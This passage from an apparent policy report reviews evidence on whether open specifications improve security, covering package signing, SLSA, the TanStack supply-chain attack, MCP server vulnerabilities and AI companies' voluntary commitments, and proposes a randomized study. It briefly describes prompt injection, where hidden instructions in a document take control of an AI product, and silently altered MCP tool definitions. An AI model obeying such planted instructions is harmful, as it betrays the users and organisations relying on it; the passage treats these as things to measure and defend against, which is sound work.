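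Signing a package, like signing a model, lets users check who published it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how many developers sign and how many of their signatures work. Maven, a registry for Java software, requires signatures, and nearly all its packages have one, but only 68.5% of those signatures worked. All the signatures on Docker Hub worked, probably because it gives developers a dedicated signing tool. On Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, 20.2% of signatures worked.

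Schorlemmer and colleagues also found no effect on signing from well-known cyberattacks or from new standards that recommended it. This suggests that developers may not follow an Appia specification simply because it exists. A requirement from a registry did raise adoption, and a good tool improved compliance. The study did not measure whether signing prevented attacks.

SLSA, the framework for recording how software was built, is also an OpenSSF project and has three main levels. At Level 1, the developer provides a record of how the package was built. At Level 2, a hosted service creates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from interfering with each other or accessing its signing keys.

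Developers find SLSA hard to use. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,523 SLSA-related discussions from 233 software projects and grouped 901 of them under complex implementation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in four large registries had a signed build record.

An attack in May 2026 showed that malicious software can carry such a record. Attackers got into the build process of TanStack, a set of tools for web developers, and published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages, all with valid signed records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeated a security firm's statement that these were Level 3 records. But according to SLSA (2026), the build service met only Level 2, and a service that met Level 3 would have prevented the attack.

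That is a fair defence, because Level 3 forbids the kind of interference the attackers used. But the defence came after the attack, and even security specialists had misread the level. Appia could have the same problem if buyers see a valid certificate and assume it covers more than it does. The records also correctly named the process that had produced the packages, but attackers were controlling that process.

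*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested whether such records could help users avoid malicious releases. It replayed 12 past attacks in which someone had stolen a developer's login or publishing key, and applied a rule that rejects a new release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. The rule caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding the missing evidence. Refusing to install anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41.

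Waiting presumably works because other people find and remove most malicious releases quickly. It would work less well if everyone waited, and it can delay an urgent security fix. But a crude rule did better than a sophisticated one in this test, so Appia's members should compare their requirements with simpler alternatives before asking suppliers to adopt them. None of these studies compares how often attackers succeed against projects with and without SLSA, which buyers would most want to know.

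### Has open development made the Model Context Protocol secure?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the closest thing to a test of this approach in AI. Anyone can read the specification, rival companies maintain it together, and developers have used it to build tens of thousands of programs, called servers, that connect AI to tools and data. Its adoption has been a clear success, but its security record is much weaker.

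*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) analysed 67,057 servers from six public registries. Its scanning tool identified 833 of them, about 1.2%, as vulnerable. The paper also found that the registries did little to check who owned a server or what it did, so an attacker could take over a listing that users already trusted.

Results from running servers looked worse. In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 publicly reachable servers and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Of these servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common way to control access, though some may have had another form of login or offered only public information. Many were probably experiments, since 41.6% of the servers Padilla had confirmed disappeared within three days. The two studies used different methods on different servers, so they do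 not show that MCP became less secure between 2025 and 2026.

Servers can also change after a company has approved them. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined MCP's registry and found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or internet address. Two in five had done so without changing any identifier, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity security finding. If 10% of the other servers had such a finding, about 25% of the silently changed ones would. The changes may not cause the flaws, since a careless developer might be responsible for both.

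Most of these weaknesses are in servers that independent developers built, so the specification's maintainers cannot repair them. But *Same Name, Different Server* also found a flaw that the shared registry's maintainers could fix. The registry does not track versions of tool definitions, which tell an AI model what a tool does, so a bank could approve one definition and later receive another without noticing.

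Better specifications also take time to reach users. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covered 8,401 projects, more than half of them abandoned or of little value. Only 27.9% of clients, the AI applications that connect to servers, had adopted a newer way of connecting, and the older one was still widely used after MCP's maintainers had advised against it. The July 2026 version of MCP may spread just as slowly. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this version moves optional features out of the core. This could improve security indirectly by leaving developers less code to get wrong. The maintainers have also been working on security directly, but it is too early to know whether deployed servers have become safer.

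MCP shows that hundreds of companies can agree on a specification and adopt it widely while many of the products built on it remain insecure. It does not prove that open development is bad for security, because none of these studies measured a comparable protocol owned by one company, and openness is part of the reason outsiders could find so many flaws. Anthropic also owned MCP until December 2025, so the two 2025 studies describe a period before the foundation took over.

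OpenSSF has also started working on AI. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* describes a new guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. In the Linux Foundation's survey *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), teams with formal AI security policies reported being better prepared for new threats. This is weak evidence, since a team may feel prepared simply because it has a policy.

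### Did AI companies keep their promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

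The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because it may have kept its security measures secret for good reason. Some signatories also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Membership may have helped, but these companies were also the largest developers and among the first to sign, so selection effects could easily explain the result. The scoring was simple enough for others to check, but a yes-or-no question gives a superficial safety test the same score as a thorough one.

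Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove it has done so, assign duties to the right part of the supply chain, and let the public check the results. A good specification could do all of this, so the study supports Appia's basic idea, though it gives little reason to expect companies to comply without pressure.

The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, relies more on expert judgement. For its December 2025 edition, independent reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent advanced AI from causing an existential catastrophe. Other reviewers might have graded more generously, but only a large difference of opinion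 would have produced good grades.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 comparison that marked Anthropic down on replication, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would score only 52%. OpenAI hopes to turn emerging practices into specifications. If Appia's members did this by copying the best of what developers already promise, the result would improve on every current framework but still lack about half of what the criteria cover.

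These scores describe documents and disclosures. There is more direct evidence that outside testing can make a product safer. OpenAI repaired flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from American government testers. OpenAI also credits British government testers with improvements to its safeguards against biological misuse, but does not describe the improvements, so outsiders cannot judge their size. In both cases, skilled testers had access to the system and OpenAI acted on what they found. OpenAI made these repairs without a specification, though one could make such testing routine.

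### A study that could measure the effect

None of the studies described here links a specification written by an AI foundation to fewer incidents. They measure flaws, scores or published promises, and none compares suppliers before and after they adopted such a specification. Only a systematic search of the research literature could establish that nobody has made this comparison. Insurers and cloud companies may have relevant unpublished data.

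Appia's members could help researchers run such a study, because no company has adopted their specifications yet. Suppose 80 integrators want to conform, but assessors can handle only 40 in the first year. Researchers could draw lots to decide who goes first and use the other 40 as a comparison group. This would largely remove the selection effects that make studies of Responsible Care hard to interpret.

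Independent testers would give both groups the same secret tests every three months, starting before anyone had adopted the specification. For example, they could measure how often hidden instructions in a document take control of an AI product. The effect of the specification would be

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (W₂ − W₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the early adopters' average results before and after adoption, and W₁ and W₂ are the waiting group's results at the same times. If the attacks' success rate fell from 30% to 18% for early adopters and from 31% to 26% for the waiting group, the effect would be −12 − (−5) = −7 percentage points. Without the waiting group, researchers would credit the specification with the full 12-point drop, although 5 of those points probably came from something else, such as better models.

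The testers could also measure how long companies take to repair flaws. They would report each flaw privately, then repeat the test until the flaw was gone or the study ended. Researchers would have to count unrepaired flaws as still open, because leaving them out would make the slowest companies look faster than they are.

Incidents would be the hardest outcome to measure. Suppose each company has a serious incident every two years on average, and the specification prevents 30% of them. If incidents are independent, researchers would need about 300 company-years of data in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 40 companies per group, that would take more than seven years. Researchers could get an answer from test results within a year. If the standard deviation of the companies' score changes were 10 percentage points, the same 80 companies would be enough to detect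 a difference of about 6 points.

Companies that look harder for incidents report more of them, so both groups should use the same definition of an incident and the same monitoring from the start. Only one group would have to meet Appia's other requirements.

Researchers should record adoption and compliance separately from these outcomes. If companies adopted the specification but assessors found that few complied, the requirements might be too difficult or expensive. If companies complied but their test results did not improve, the requirements would probably be wrong. The main comparison should still include every company in its original group, because those that comply may have been the most careful from the start.

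This design would work for integrators, but there are too few frontier developers to divide into groups. Many integrators also use the same few models, so if OpenAI changed its own practices during the study, products in both groups might become safer and the comparison would miss the benefit. Researchers could instead test each developer's models repeatedly before and after it adopted a specification, ideally with several developers adopting it at different times. They would be less certain of the cause because models change so often, but they could see whether safeguards became harder to break.

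Researchers would have to start testing before Appia publishes its first specification. Once it is published, some companies will begin to follow it before it officially takes effect, and researchers will no longer be able to measure how those companies' products performed without it.
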